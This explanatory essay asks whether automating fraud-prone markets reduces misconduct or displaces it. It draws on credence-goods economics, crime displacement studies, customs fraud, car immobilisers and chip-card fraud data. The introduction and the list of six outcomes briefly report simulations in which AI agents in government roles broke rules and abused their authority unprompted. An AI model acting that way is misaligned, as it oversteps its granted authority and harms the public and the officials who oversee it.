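# Automation in fraud-prone markets: is misconduct removed or relocated?

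## What is a trust-poor market, and where can misconduct go when it is automated?

A trust-poor market is one where one side cannot easily check what the other delivers and where cheating is common. Car repair is a familiar example. Suppose a car's cooler starts to leak. The mechanic finds either that the cooler is broken and needs an expensive replacement, or that a gasket has worn out and the leak needs only a cheap new seal. The owner learns only the price and that the car runs again, but a car runs just as well after a needless repair as after a necessary one.

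Car owners have some reason to worry about repairs. In their study of car repair fraud, Rasch and Waibel report that faulty repairs ranked first among American consumer complaints in a 2010 survey, and that California's Bureau of Auto Repair closed some of one chain's shops for overcharging and making unnecessary repairs.

Shops, banks and governments increasingly put software in charge of payments, ratings, prices, inspections and advice in markets like this one, and they usually expect this to reduce cheating. Cheating may fall, but it may also move to a part of the deal that the software does not cover, to the data it reads, or to the people who run it. Some AI systems also break rules without anyone telling them to. Most of this pattern already exists in the garage without software.

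### Three ways to cheat on one repair

Economists call the gap in knowledge between mechanic and owner an information asymmetry. Most purchases involve a little of it, but a shopper can inspect a coat before paying, and a drinker knows after one glass whether a wine is any good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence good for a service, such as a repair, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Medical treatment, financial advice and a taxi ride through an unfamiliar city are also credence goods.

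*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses the example of a car's leaking cooler to distinguish three kinds of fraud. Undertreatment is when the cooler is broken but the mechanic replaces only the gasket, so the car may run for a few days and then leak again. Overtreatment is when the mechanic fits a new cooler although a gasket would have been enough. Overcharging is when the mechanic fits a gasket and bills for a cooler. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labour. Overcharging at first only moves money from the owner to the mechanic, but owners who fear it put off repairs, pay for second opinions or stop buying. In the worst case the market breaks down, much as the economist George Akerlof argued that a used-car market can when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad.

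Car owners are traditionally advised to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) examines how this advice changes the mechanic's incentives. Without the check, a dishonest mechanic has no reason to fit an unneeded cooler, because the owner can be charged for one that was never fitted. Asking for the old part prevents this, but the mechanic can still replace a sound cooler if the owner doesn't know enough to see that it was sound. The check therefore blocks overcharging but makes overtreatment worthwhile. The owner still pays for an unneeded cooler, and a working one is scrapped.

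The check does achieve something, as a simple example shows. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), whose experiments include AI experts, uses a market simple enough to calculate by hand. A customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and a solved problem is worth 10 to them. The big repair costs the expert 6 and solves either problem. The small repair costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

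If customers can check nothing, a selfish expert always does the small repair and charges the price of the big one. Customers who foresee this expect a working car only half the time, so their expected gain at a price *p* is 5 − *p*. That beats 1.6 only if *p* is at most 3.4. Prices in this market are whole numbers, and competition settles them at 3, which leaves the customer with 2 on average and the expert with 1. Honest repairs would cost the expert 4 on average and always be worth 10 to the customer, for a joint gain of 6. The possibility of fraud therefore halves the joint gain, even though customers foresee it.

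If the customer can see which repair the expert carried out, fraud moves from overcharging to overtreatment. At a given price for the big repair, an expert who overcharged kept that price minus 2, while one who overtreats keeps that price minus 6. Each fraudulent repair therefore earns 4 less, which should tempt fewer experts to cheat.

Economists call this check verifiability. The main alternative is liability, which requires the expert to solve the problem, as an enforceable warranty does. Each still allows a different set of frauds.

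| Customer's protection | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | possible | possible, but overcharging pays more | possible |
| Verifiability (customer sees which repair took place) | possible | possible | blocked |
| Liability (expert must solve the problem) | blocked | possible, but overcharging pays more | possible |

Prices determine whether an expert takes the remaining opportunities to cheat. If verifiability holds, and a big repair costs the expert 6 and a small one 2, then charging 7 and 3 earns the expert 1 either way and leaves no reason to lie. At 8 and 3, each needless big repair earns an extra 1. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market reaches honest prices on its own if customers are alike, if they stay with the expert who made the diagnosis, and if either verifiability or liability holds. These conditions are demanding because real customers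 differ, some take the diagnosis and leave, and warranties are hard to enforce.

### Why people expect software to help

Much of automation's appeal is that it offers a check with no stake in the outcome. The idea is old. James Ritty, an Ohio saloon keeper, wanted to stop employees from pocketing customers' money and patented the first cash register on 4 November 1879, according to the Library of Congress in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (2010). Later owners of the business added a paper roll for further security. Advertisements called an early model the "Incorruptible Cashier".

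People now make the same case for AI. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, point out that algorithms have no interests of their own and decide consistently, whatever the hour or workload. They see the greatest promise where the officials who should fight corruption are corrupt, since a process with no human in it leaves no official to bribe. Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, made this argument in September 2025 when he presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Five months later, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot.

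The argument holds for the software, but it does not cover the people who write the software, supply its data and hold its passwords, any of whom can take a bribe. Consistency also has a drawback, because a bad rule harms everyone it applies to, while a clerk with a bad habit harms only the people in one queue.

The other hope is that software leaves a record. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) says that AI decision makers can in principle be transparent and open to audit, but that bias in algorithms makes them less impartial than many people expect. A record deters cheating only if somebody reads it and nobody with a motive can alter it. The paper roll in a cash register met both conditions as long as the shop owner read it and the staff were the suspects, but many later systems do not meet them.

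### Fixed rules, trained models and AI agents

"Automation" covers at least three kinds of system, and they fail in different ways.

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person writes in advance. Taximeters follow fixed rules, and so do many checks on online orders. PayPal's *Rules based vs machine learning in fraud prevention* gives the example of a shop that refuses to ship an order when the buyer's internet address is in one country and the billing address in another. Staff can see at once why the system refused an order, which makes mistakes easy to find. But a fraudster who works out the rule can avoid triggering it, and the rule also catches honest people who are travelling. An honest person or transaction that a system wrongly flags as fraudulent is a false positive.

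A model scores cases instead. Its developers train it on many past transactions, some of them known frauds, and it estimates how closely a new transaction resembles the frauds. Somebody then chooses the score above which the system blocks a payment. This method suits payments because payment fraud tends to come to light. American Express' *Payment Services Fraud Detection Using AI* explains that reports of bad transactions keep flowing back to the payment network, which can use them in its scoring. A model has much less to learn from in markets for credence goods. A car owner who never finds out about the needless cooler never reports it, so a model trained on complaints learns only about the clumsier cheats. Corruption poses a similar problem. Köbis and colleagues describe a Brazilian project that calculates corruption scores for individuals from past convictions, and they warn that such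 data carry the bias of any political agenda behind the prosecutions.

Even a good model produces many false positives when fraud is rare. If 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will block about 108 payments, about 100 of them from honest customers. Raising the threshold for blocking a payment spares some of these customers but lets more fraud through.

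An AI agent is an AI model that acts for someone, for example by choosing, buying, selling or writing listings. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of four British regulators, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that plans and carries out actions on a user's behalf. An agent has far more room to cheat than a rule or a score, because it can act in ways nobody scripted, including through messages and deals, while a rule or a score leads to a decision about someone else's conduct.

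### Where the misconduct can go

When software takes over part of a trust-poor market, the misconduct can go in six directions.

1. Misconduct falls. In Hungary, electronic cash registers raised revenue from value added tax by 15% in the sectors concerned, according to an OECD release that IBET (2017) republished, which suggests that shops hid fewer sales.
2. Misconduct moves to another place, time, target or method because the first was blocked, which criminologists call displacement. A thief who can no longer use a copied card at a till or cash machine (card-present fraud) may use the card's details online or by phone (card-not-present fraud).
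3. People game the rule, meaning that they change their behaviour or data to get a better result than they deserve. A taxi driver who takes a detour gets a higher fare from a meter that works perfectly.
4. People spoof the system by feeding it false signals, such as a forged identity, a sham order or a doctored sensor reading. A driver could make the same meter register kilometres that the taxi never drove.
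5. Someone captures the system, which means controlling it for their own gain, from inside or outside. Some shop owners equip their cash registers with software that hides sales from the tax office, as the OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013) documents.
6. The system itself cheats without an order to do so, which is system misconduct. In simulations by Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, AI agents in government roles broke rules and abused their authority, although the simulation's design did not steer them towards corruption.

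These outcomes are not always easy to tell apart. A driver who tampers with the inside of the taximeter is arguably capturing it rather than spoofing it. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. A city can discourage detours by raising the fixed charge per ride, which rewards drivers for serving many customers rather than driving long routes. If the meter's reading is false, changing the tariff does not help, and the city has to protect the device.

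Several outcomes can also occur together, as they did with the cash register. It made theft by staff harder, as Ritty intended. It also produced records that tax offices came to rely on, but the owner controlled the machine and had a motive to falsify them. An owner with a plain cash box could skim some of the takings, and the OECD explains that suppression software also lets the owner rebuild the records to match. Quebec's revenue agency put its losses from such techniques at 417 million Canadian dollars for 2007–2008. Governments, including Hungary's, responded with registers that are harder to manipulate. Whether the cash register reduced cheating therefore depends on whose cheating one counts and over what period.

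A fall in fraud where a measure applies does not show how much fraud has fallen overall. The net effect is that fall minus any rise the measure causes elsewhere. If new card terminals cut fraud at tills by 100 million dollars but push 40 million of it online, the net reduction is 60 million dollars. Misconduct can also fall elsewhere. Thieves who do not know which shops have the new terminals may avoid the whole street, and criminologists call such a fall beyond the protected targets a diffusion of benefits.

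Rates can mislead in a similar way. The payments industry measures fraud in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a rate of 10 basis points means 10 cents lost per 100 dollars spent. If the rate drops from 10 to 8 while spending doubles from 1 billion to 2 billion dollars, losses rise from 1 million to 1.6 million. Both the rate and the net effect include only detected fraud. For example, a garage that stops charging for coolers it never installed and starts installing ones customers don't need will probably receive fewer complaints.

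## When one kind of crime is blocked, how much of it moves elsewhere?

Over more than 30 years of research, criminologists have mostly found that locks, patrols and cameras do not simply move crime elsewhere, as critics have long claimed they do. If blocked crime did simply move, automating a low-trust market would achieve little, because cheats who lost one channel would take up another. But that research mainly covers burglary and other offences that happen in a particular place, and the results of a careful study of customs fraud are less encouraging.

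### Why offenders sometimes stop

Suppose police patrol a housing estate every night and the landlord fits strong locks and gates at the back of half the houses. A burglar who used to work there can go to another estate, come by day, choose an unprotected house, break in at the front, or take up shoplifting. Criminologists call these displacement of place, time, target, method and type of crime. If police arrest the burglar but the houses stay easy to break into, someone else may burgle them.

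How much crime one expects to move elsewhere depends on what one thinks drives it. On one view, some people are disposed to offend, so blocking one kind of crime only pushes them toward others. Against this, the criminologist Nick Tilley asks whether crime would rise if everybody removed their locks and alarms. Almost anyone would say yes, and if so, adding locks must lower it.

The rival view is that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, within the limits of what they know how to do. A burglar on an unfamiliar estate does not know which houses are empty or how to get away. Bennett and Wright (1984), in *Burglars on Burglary*, found that only 43% of the burglars they asked would look for another target when something stopped them. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Some people working in street drug and prostitution markets told Weisburd and colleagues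 (2006) that they would not move because other offenders controlled the places they could have gone.

The same reasoning explains diffusion of benefits. Burglars avoid streets that they wrongly believe police patrol, and they may also decide that the houses they could still burgle are not worth the trip.

### Measuring how much moved

To find out how much crime moved, researchers need counts from three areas: the protected area (A), its surroundings (B), and a control area far enough away that the measure should not affect it (C). Bowers and Johnson (2003) combined these counts into a weighted displacement quotient, in which 0 stands for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it:

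(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rise from 50 to 60 in the surroundings, and stay at 200 in the control area. Relative to the control area, burglaries change by 60/200 − 50/200 = 0.05 in the surroundings and by 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20 in the protected area. Dividing the first change by the second gives a displacement quotient of −0.25, which means a quarter of the reduction moved to the surroundings. The measure prevented 40 burglaries in the protected area and caused 10 nearby, for a net reduction of 30.

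The control area can change the result. Suppose every other number stays the same, but burglaries in the control area fall from 200 to 160 because crime is falling across the whole city. Without the measure, we would then expect 80 burglaries in the protected area and 40 in the surroundings. The measure therefore prevented 20 burglaries in the protected area and moved 20 to the surroundings, so the quotient is −1. Someone who looked only at these two areas would still think the measure had eliminated 30 burglaries.

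If the measure worked in the protected area, a quotient above zero means that the surroundings benefited too. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that crime moving to the surroundings offset some of the gain, and one below −1 means that the measure did more harm than good. The result also depends on how widely researchers define the surroundings. They miss crime that moved further away if the area is too small, and ordinary ups and downs in crime hide the change if it is too large.

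### What three reviews found

The best-known count is in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), a review of more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach changes the setting of a crime, for instance with locks or gates, rather than trying to reform the offender. Of the evaluations, 102 looked for displacement or for diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the measure's intended target. These yielded 574 observations, of which 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion. Only 13 studies had the data for a weighted displacement quotient. In those studies, displacement was partial where it occurred, and diffusion was slightly more likely.

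These percentages are less reliable than they look. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which keeps the evaluations in its online library, cautions that many had designs too weak to support a confident answer, and that a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data. The percentages are also shares of observations, not crimes, so a project that moved ten burglaries counts as much as one that moved a thousand.

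Researchers have also mostly studied whether crime moves to nearby streets, the kind of displacement that matters least for automated markets. They found such movement in 23% of those checks. Crime moved to other times in 36% of the observations that checked for it and to other targets in 33%, but these made up only 5% and 14% of all observations. These kinds may be more common, or researchers may look for them only when they already suspect them. Software is most likely to make offenders change their methods. Guerette and Bowers found 49 observations that checked for this, but judged most of the designs too poor for a reliable estimate. One better study followed a British scheme that put gates across the alleys behind houses. After a delay, more burglars came in through the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

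Studies of policing show similar results. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 suitable studies of measures such as patrols and crackdowns in small areas, and pooled the results of the 16 that had enough data for a meta-analysis. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas. It did not rise significantly nearby, and was more likely to fall there too.

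Studies of a few streets could miss crime that moves farther away, but studies of whole districts or cities should catch more of it. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) reviews 43 quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment) in medium-sized and large areas, 20 of them in a meta-analysis. On average the measures reduced crime, and the pooled results showed no significant evidence of displacement or of diffusion of benefits to nearby areas. It is therefore safer to expect no harm outside the protected area than to count on a benefit there.

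### Importers who changed their method

Customs fraud is closer to the cheating in low-trust markets, because it depends on documents and on what an official can check. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a reform in the Philippines, where the government required private firms to inspect imports from nine Asian countries and territories before the goods left port. Shipments with a declared value under 5,000 dollars were exempt, so importers avoided inspection by splitting large shipments or declaring a false value. In 1990 the government lowered the limit without warning, to 2,500 dollars in May and to 500 in November. Imports from all other countries needed no inspection, so they served as the control group.

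The reform reduced the kind of duty avoidance it targeted. Shipments worth between 500 and 5,000 dollars fell from 5.1% to 3.7% of imports from the inspected countries, while their share of other imports stayed at 1.9%. But more goods went to export processing zones, where licensed factories can import materials without paying duty and where the inspections did not apply. The zones' share of imports from the inspected countries rose from 4.9% to 9.1%, while their share of other imports rose from 5.2% to 5.7%. In Yang's main estimate, the reform cut the small shipments' share of imports by 1.7 percentage points and raised the zones' share by 2.7 points. Yang could not statistically rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same.

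Burglary mostly does not move elsewhere when it is blocked, but much of this smuggling did, which Yang explains by the difference between fixed and recurring costs. Splitting shipments takes little preparation but costs something every time. Using a zone requires a large outlay at the start, since the importer needs a presence there or a willing partner, but costs little after that. In Yang's model, an importer who could owe duties of *T* and smuggles a share *s* of the goods gains *Ts* − *cs*² − *F*, where *F* is the fixed cost of the method and *c* sets how fast penalties and bribes grow with the share smuggled. The best share to smuggle is *T*/2*c*, which yields a gain of *T*²/4*c* − *F*.

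In an invented example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, an importer has 100 in duties at stake. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a *c* of 100, so the importer smuggles half the goods and gains 25. Using a zone has a fixed cost of 20 and a *c* of 62.5. The importer would smuggle 80% of the goods there but gain only 20, and so keeps splitting shipments. Inspections then double the *c* for splitting to 200, which cuts the gain from splitting to 12.5. The importer moves to the zone and smuggles 80% of the goods instead of half.

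A smaller importer with 50 at stake would lose 10 by moving to the zone, so it stays put and cuts the smuggled share from 25% to 12.5%. With these numbers, moving is profitable only for importers with more than about 85 at stake, so the crackdown leads smaller smugglers to cheat less and larger ones to cheat more.

The Philippine data fit this account. Goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes moved to the zones more, as expected if importers weigh the duty they can save against the cost of moving. The tariff pattern also counts against the more innocent explanation that importers only wanted to avoid inspection delays, which do not depend on the tariff.

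Yang estimates that the reform cost the government 36.8 million dollars net over 15 months, including 33.3 million in duties lost through the zones. For the zone losses, Yang counts every extra dollar of goods in the zones as lost revenue at the average tariff, though some of the firms may have moved their factories there and legally stopped paying duty. On the other hand, Yang could not observe every other way of avoiding duty. Even without the zone losses, the reform looks like a poor bargain, since the extra inspections cost 28.0 million dollars and brought in only 21.9 million in extra duties.

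Corrupt officials can make displacement worse. In *Smuggling and Border Enforcement*, Kim and Tajima (2023) argue that fences and patrols reduce smuggling only if smugglers are not colluding with officials at legal crossings. Where smugglers do collude, they argue, enforcement diverts the goods without reducing the total.

### Car thieves and the immobiliser

The engine immobiliser, an early example of an automated check, is an electronic device that keeps a car from starting without its own key. This prevents hot-wiring, which was a popular way to steal cars. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from October 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used Dutch records for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008 to compare cars built before and after the device became standard. Because it became standard in different years for different models, they could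 separate its effect from those of a car's age and general trends in theft.

The device cut the risk of theft by 72%. Older cars without it became about 26% more likely to be stolen, although this estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtract the second figure from the first to get a net fall of 46%. This is a rough calculation, because it assumes equal numbers of protected and unprotected cars. The increase in thefts of older cars offset roughly a third of the gain, but only temporarily, because old cars are eventually scrapped. Thieves do not seem to have turned to motorcycles, whose theft rate had been falling since at least 1995. Each prevented theft cost about 1,500 euros, a fraction of the benefit to society.

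The effect of immobilisers also depends on how many cars have them. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, summarises a Home Office report by Nick Morgan and colleagues that compared countries where immobilisers spread at different speeds. At first they had little effect on car theft, because thieves switched to older cars. The large fall came once most cars had one. Someone evaluating immobilisers after two or three years might have concluded that they had failed.

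An evaluation that stopped after ten years would have been too optimistic. At first thieves had to steal the key or haul the car away on a truck. According to van Ours and Vollaard, they took about ten years to find a way around the device, by taking over the electronics that control the engine. Many newer cars unlock and start when they detect a signal from a nearby key, and thieves now manipulate that signal. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, victims reported such manipulation in 36% of vehicle thefts in the year to March 2020, according to a factsheet on the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), and in 58% of car thefts in the year to March 2024, according to *Urgent Government action needed as keyless car thefts continue to soar* (Jervis, 2025).

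Glantz, Williams and Greig report in *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK* that total vehicle thefts also rose, by 75% in a decade, after declining for 20 years until 2013. They describe manufacturers as caught in an expensive "arms race" with thieves, but they also blame thin police resources, so the new tools are not the whole explanation. The Sun (Malaysia), covering their research, reported that a modern theft device often costs more than 20,000 pounds. As in Yang's pattern, the fixed cost is high, so it makes sense for a gang that steals many cars but not for a teenager who wants a joyride.

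The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans electronic devices used in vehicle theft. It became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

### Does any of this carry over to fraud?

Much of the good news about displacement of street crime depends on distance, which hardly matters in fraud. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the offender and victim had no contact in 79% of fraud incidents in the year to March 2025, and in 90% of bank and credit account fraud incidents. A burglar may avoid the next estate because its streets are unfamiliar, but fraud has no similar barrier. It also has no surrounding area of the kind used in the displacement quotient. The nearest equivalent may be another bank, another website or another country.

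Offenders still need the skill to switch to a new method. Most people who could hot-wire a car could not reprogram one, which is probably a large part of why immobilisers worked for so long. But skill is a weaker barrier once offenders can buy a device that replaces it.

Scale should also make fraudsters more likely to switch methods. A burglar has to break into each house separately, while a fraudster can send one message to thousands of people. In Yang's model, a larger amount at stake makes switching profitable for more offenders, because the fixed cost of a new method stays the same. This is an inference from the model, not a measured result, since Yang studied one reform in one country. The same reasoning suggests that automated checks will discourage casual cheats more than organised ones.

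The consistency that makes software attractive can also help people evade it. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* tested ways of enforcing a ban on fish sales, using mystery shoppers to find out which vendors still sold hake in secret. Random inspections worked much better than inspections on a predictable schedule. More frequent inspections, meant to stop vendors from selling at other times, backfired because vendors learned faster how to cheat. A fixed rule that checks every transaction the same way gives cheats even more practice.

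Crime survey figures for England and Wales can't show whether thieves became fraudsters. The ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) estimates 4.5 million fraud incidents and 2.6 million thefts in the year to March 2026. Theft has fallen since the mid-1990s, and fraud has risen since the survey began to measure it in the year to March 2017. But nobody knows how many of the fraudsters used to steal, and much of the fall in theft came before the fraud series starts. Nor did the rise in fraud cancel out the fall in other crime, since the survey's total, including fraud, was 14% lower in the year to March 2026 than in the year to March 2017.

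Police figures would not settle the matter, because victims reported only about 36% of the survey's main crimes to the police, excluding fraud and computer misuse. The supply of police data on fraud has paused while the City of London Police moves to a new reporting system. The survey avoids the reporting problem by asking people directly, but it leaves out crimes against businesses and public bodies. It also misses fraud the victim never noticed, such as a needless car repair.

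A regulator who wants to know whether automation reduced fraud therefore has to count offences in every channel the fraud could have moved to. In the earlier example, offences fell from 100 to 60 in the protected area and rose from 50 to 60 in its surroundings. If 25 further offences appeared online and nobody counted them, the quotient would still be −0.25 and the apparent gain would still be 30 offences, but the real gain would be 5.

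Counting incidents is not enough to measure displacement, because some offences do more harm than others. Criminologists call displacement benign when a less serious crime replaces a worse one, as when a burglar takes up shoplifting, and malign when the replacement is worse. The usual way to compare the two crimes is to put a money value on the harm from each. If a new check stops 1,000 thefts of $50 each and the thieves commit 100 frauds of $1,000 each instead, the number of offences falls by 90% but the losses double.

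## Did chip cards remove card fraud or move it?

Like a car immobiliser, the chip on a payment card is an automatic check that a thief cannot pass without the original. Card counterfeiting has almost ended in countries that fully adopted chips. Some counterfeiters probably moved to online fraud, as many accounts claim, but growth in online shopping can also raise online fraud figures without any criminal changing method, and American debit card data show no surge in online fraud after chips arrived. A clearer change came later, when other people's cards and accounts became harder to use and more of the losses came from criminals tricking the owners into sending the money themselves.

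### Why criminals can copy a stripe but not a chip

A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time a machine reads it. Criminals hide readers in the card slots of cash machines and ticket machines to steal this data, which they can then copy onto another card. A till that reads only the stripe cannot tell the two cards apart. A chip uses a secret key that stays inside it to compute a new code for every payment, and the bank that issued the card checks the code. A thief who records the code cannot reuse it, because the bank will not accept it a second time.

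The chip proves that the card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is the owner. Many countries therefore also require a PIN, so a lost or stolen card is of little use in a shop. Neither protects online purchases in which the buyer only types in the card's details.

Counterfeit fraud on British cards has fallen almost continuously since 2008. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from British banks and card companies, puts it at £4.7 million in 2025, out of £594.9 million in total card fraud. Criminals still copy magnetic stripes in Britain, but they typically use the copies in countries that have not yet adopted chip cards. This relocated fraud shrinks as more countries adopt them.

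### Who pays for an old terminal

A chip protects an in-store payment only if the shop's terminal can read it. American shops had little reason to buy chip terminals because the issuing bank usually bore the loss from counterfeit cards. In some countries, governments pushed through the switch to chips. In the United States, the card networks did it by changing their rules, as Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, explains in a 2025 briefing on in-store fraud.

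In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced a liability shift for 1 October 2015. From that date, a shop would bear the loss from fraud at the till if the bank had put a chip in its card and the shop had no terminal to read it. If both or neither had the technology, the bank would still pay. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

The rule let shops keep old terminals but made this expensive, which was enough to make most of them switch. The share of card-present payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards. In western Europe, almost all card-present payments were made this way by then.

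### The usual account, and a false sign of displacement

Most claims about how chip cards affect online fraud are based on countries that adopted the cards earlier than the United States. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, compared three of these countries for the Atlanta Fed. (EMV, for Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the technical standard for chip cards.) In Britain, counterfeit losses had fallen to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017. Online and other card-not-present fraud rose from 2011 to 2016, then fell to £409.4 million in 2017.

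All French banks had moved to chips by 1994, but online fraud remained the main problem there for decades. It eased once shops and banks also began to check online buyers. By 2017, 73% of French merchants supported 3-D Secure, a protocol that asks an online buyer for extra proof of identity, such as a one-time password. The card-not-present fraud rate fell from 36.4 basis points in 2015 to 26.0 in 2017.

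In Australia, card-not-present losses jumped in 2014, just after the liability shifts of 2013 and 2014. By 2017 they made up 85% of card fraud, though their growth had slowed. Counterfeit fraud also rose at first. Shops switched to chips two or three years before cash machines had to, so criminals could keep using copied stripes at cash machines. Cash machines had to follow by the end of 2016, and counterfeit fraud fell sharply in 2017. This is better evidence of displacement than the card-not-present figures, because counterfeit fraud persisted where the stripe still worked and fell once cash machines had switched to chips.

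King thought the United States might follow the same path as Britain. The US fraud rate in shops fell from 12.2 basis points in 2015 to 9.3 in 2016, while the rate for remote payments rose from 15.5 to 18.7. But King attributed the earlier rise in Britain both to criminals turning to online fraud and to people doing more of their shopping online, and only the first is displacement.

The difference matters because shopping habits alone can produce what looks like a textbook case. Suppose fraud takes 5 basis points of spending in shops and 17 basis points online, and neither rate ever changes. Now let the online share of spending grow from 33% to 61%, as the card-not-present share of spending did between 2011 and 2021 on the American debit networks that include Visa and Mastercard. The overall fraud rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending:

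- at 33% online, 0.67 × 5 + 0.33 × 17 = 9.0 basis points
- at 61% online, 0.39 × 5 + 0.61 × 17 = 12.3 basis points

The overall fraud rate rises by more than a third, although neither kind of payment has become riskier. For every $10,000 of total spending, fraud in shops falls from $3.35 to $1.95, while fraud online rises from $5.61 to $10.37. If chips had been introduced in the meantime, most observers would conclude that they had driven thieves from shops to the internet.

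Comparing the rate within each channel removes this illusion, but the test is still imperfect because it assumes that online fraud would otherwise have grown in proportion to online spending. If shops were getting better at stopping online fraud, a flat rate could hide some thieves who had moved online. The displacement quotient used for burglary would correct for such trends, but it needs a control area that the measure did not affect, and the whole American card market changed its rules on the same day.

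### What happened in the United States

American debit payments run over two kinds of network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it. They traditionally asked for a signature but dropped that requirement in 2018. Single-message networks, such as Star and Pulse, approve and settle a payment in one message. They grew out of cash machine networks and usually ask for a PIN.

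In a second 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi found no jump in the rate of online (card-not-present) fraud after the October 2015 liability shift. A jump would be expected if chips had pushed counterfeiters online. On dual-message networks, the rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, when chip payments were still rare, and by less than 2 basis points from 2015 to 2017. On single-message networks, it rose from 2.1 to 8.5 basis points before the shift and by less than 3 in the two years after it. Online fraud therefore grew more slowly on both types of network once chips began to spread.

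Hayashi's figures are hard to reconcile with King's, in which the remote fraud rate rose by 3.2 basis points in a single year. King's figures include credit cards, while Hayashi's cover only non-prepaid debit cards. The Federal Reserve has not estimated credit card fraud by channel since 2016, so a surge in remote fraud on credit cards remains possible.

The debit figures also have gaps. They come from banks subject to a federal cap on card fees, whose cards carry more than two thirds of debit spending. The Federal Reserve does not publish how these banks' payments divide between shops and the internet, so Hayashi assumes the split is the same as for the whole industry. If these banks' customers shop online more than other banks' customers, the true online fraud rate is lower than the estimate and the true rate in shops is higher. The data also do not show where criminals used lost or stolen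 cards, and Hayashi counts all of that fraud as card-present.

The surge may not have appeared because counterfeiters had little reason to switch to other kinds of fraud. American banks left the magnetic stripe on their chip cards, and a terminal that cannot read a chip may read the stripe instead. Hayashi's third briefing for the Kansas City Fed, from February 2026, extended the figures to 2023.

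| Debit card fraud, in basis points of card-present spending | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, dual-message networks | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit cards, single-message networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen cards, dual-message networks | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lost or stolen cards, single-message networks | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Eight years of chip cards cut the counterfeit rate on dual-message networks by about a ninth. The rate fell to 6.6 in 2017 but then climbed back, which Hayashi thinks may be partly due to a rise in hidden card readers. In Australia and France, the counterfeit rate was around 0.1 in 2021. Fraud with lost or stolen cards tripled on dual-message networks, where a thief usually needs no PIN. Little of this increase is likely to have moved from counterfeiting, because the counterfeit rate was no lower in 2021 than in 2015.

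Single-message networks are a better test because counterfeiting did fall there, from 4.4 basis points in 2017 to 1.7 in 2021. Their online fraud rate also declined between 2017 and 2019. Criminals can take up online fraud on any network, so these figures do not rule out displacement, but they show no sign of it.

Timing may also explain the missing surge. When Britain and other early adopters introduced chips in the 2000s, few people shopped online, and shops had not yet invested in ways to screen online orders. By 2015 American banks and shops already had several such tools, so some counterfeiters may have tried online fraud and met better defences. Hayashi notes that the American card-not-present rate was lower than the Australian and French rates until very recently, and those rates stayed above 20 basis points until 2019 and 2020. Both explanations could be true, and the data cannot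 separate them. If the stripe is the main reason, the American case is weak evidence about displacement, because the United States never fully blocked the original fraud.

By 2023, Australia and Europe had much lower card fraud rates in shops than the United States, and lower rates online too. The overall card-present fraud rate was 1.0 basis points in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, compared with 14.2 on American dual-message networks and 5.1 on single-message ones. Online, the rate was 19.2 in Australia and 10.3 in the EEA, and both American rates were higher. Any fraud that moved online when Australia and Europe adopted chips did not leave them worse off in the long run than a country that kept the magnetic stripe.

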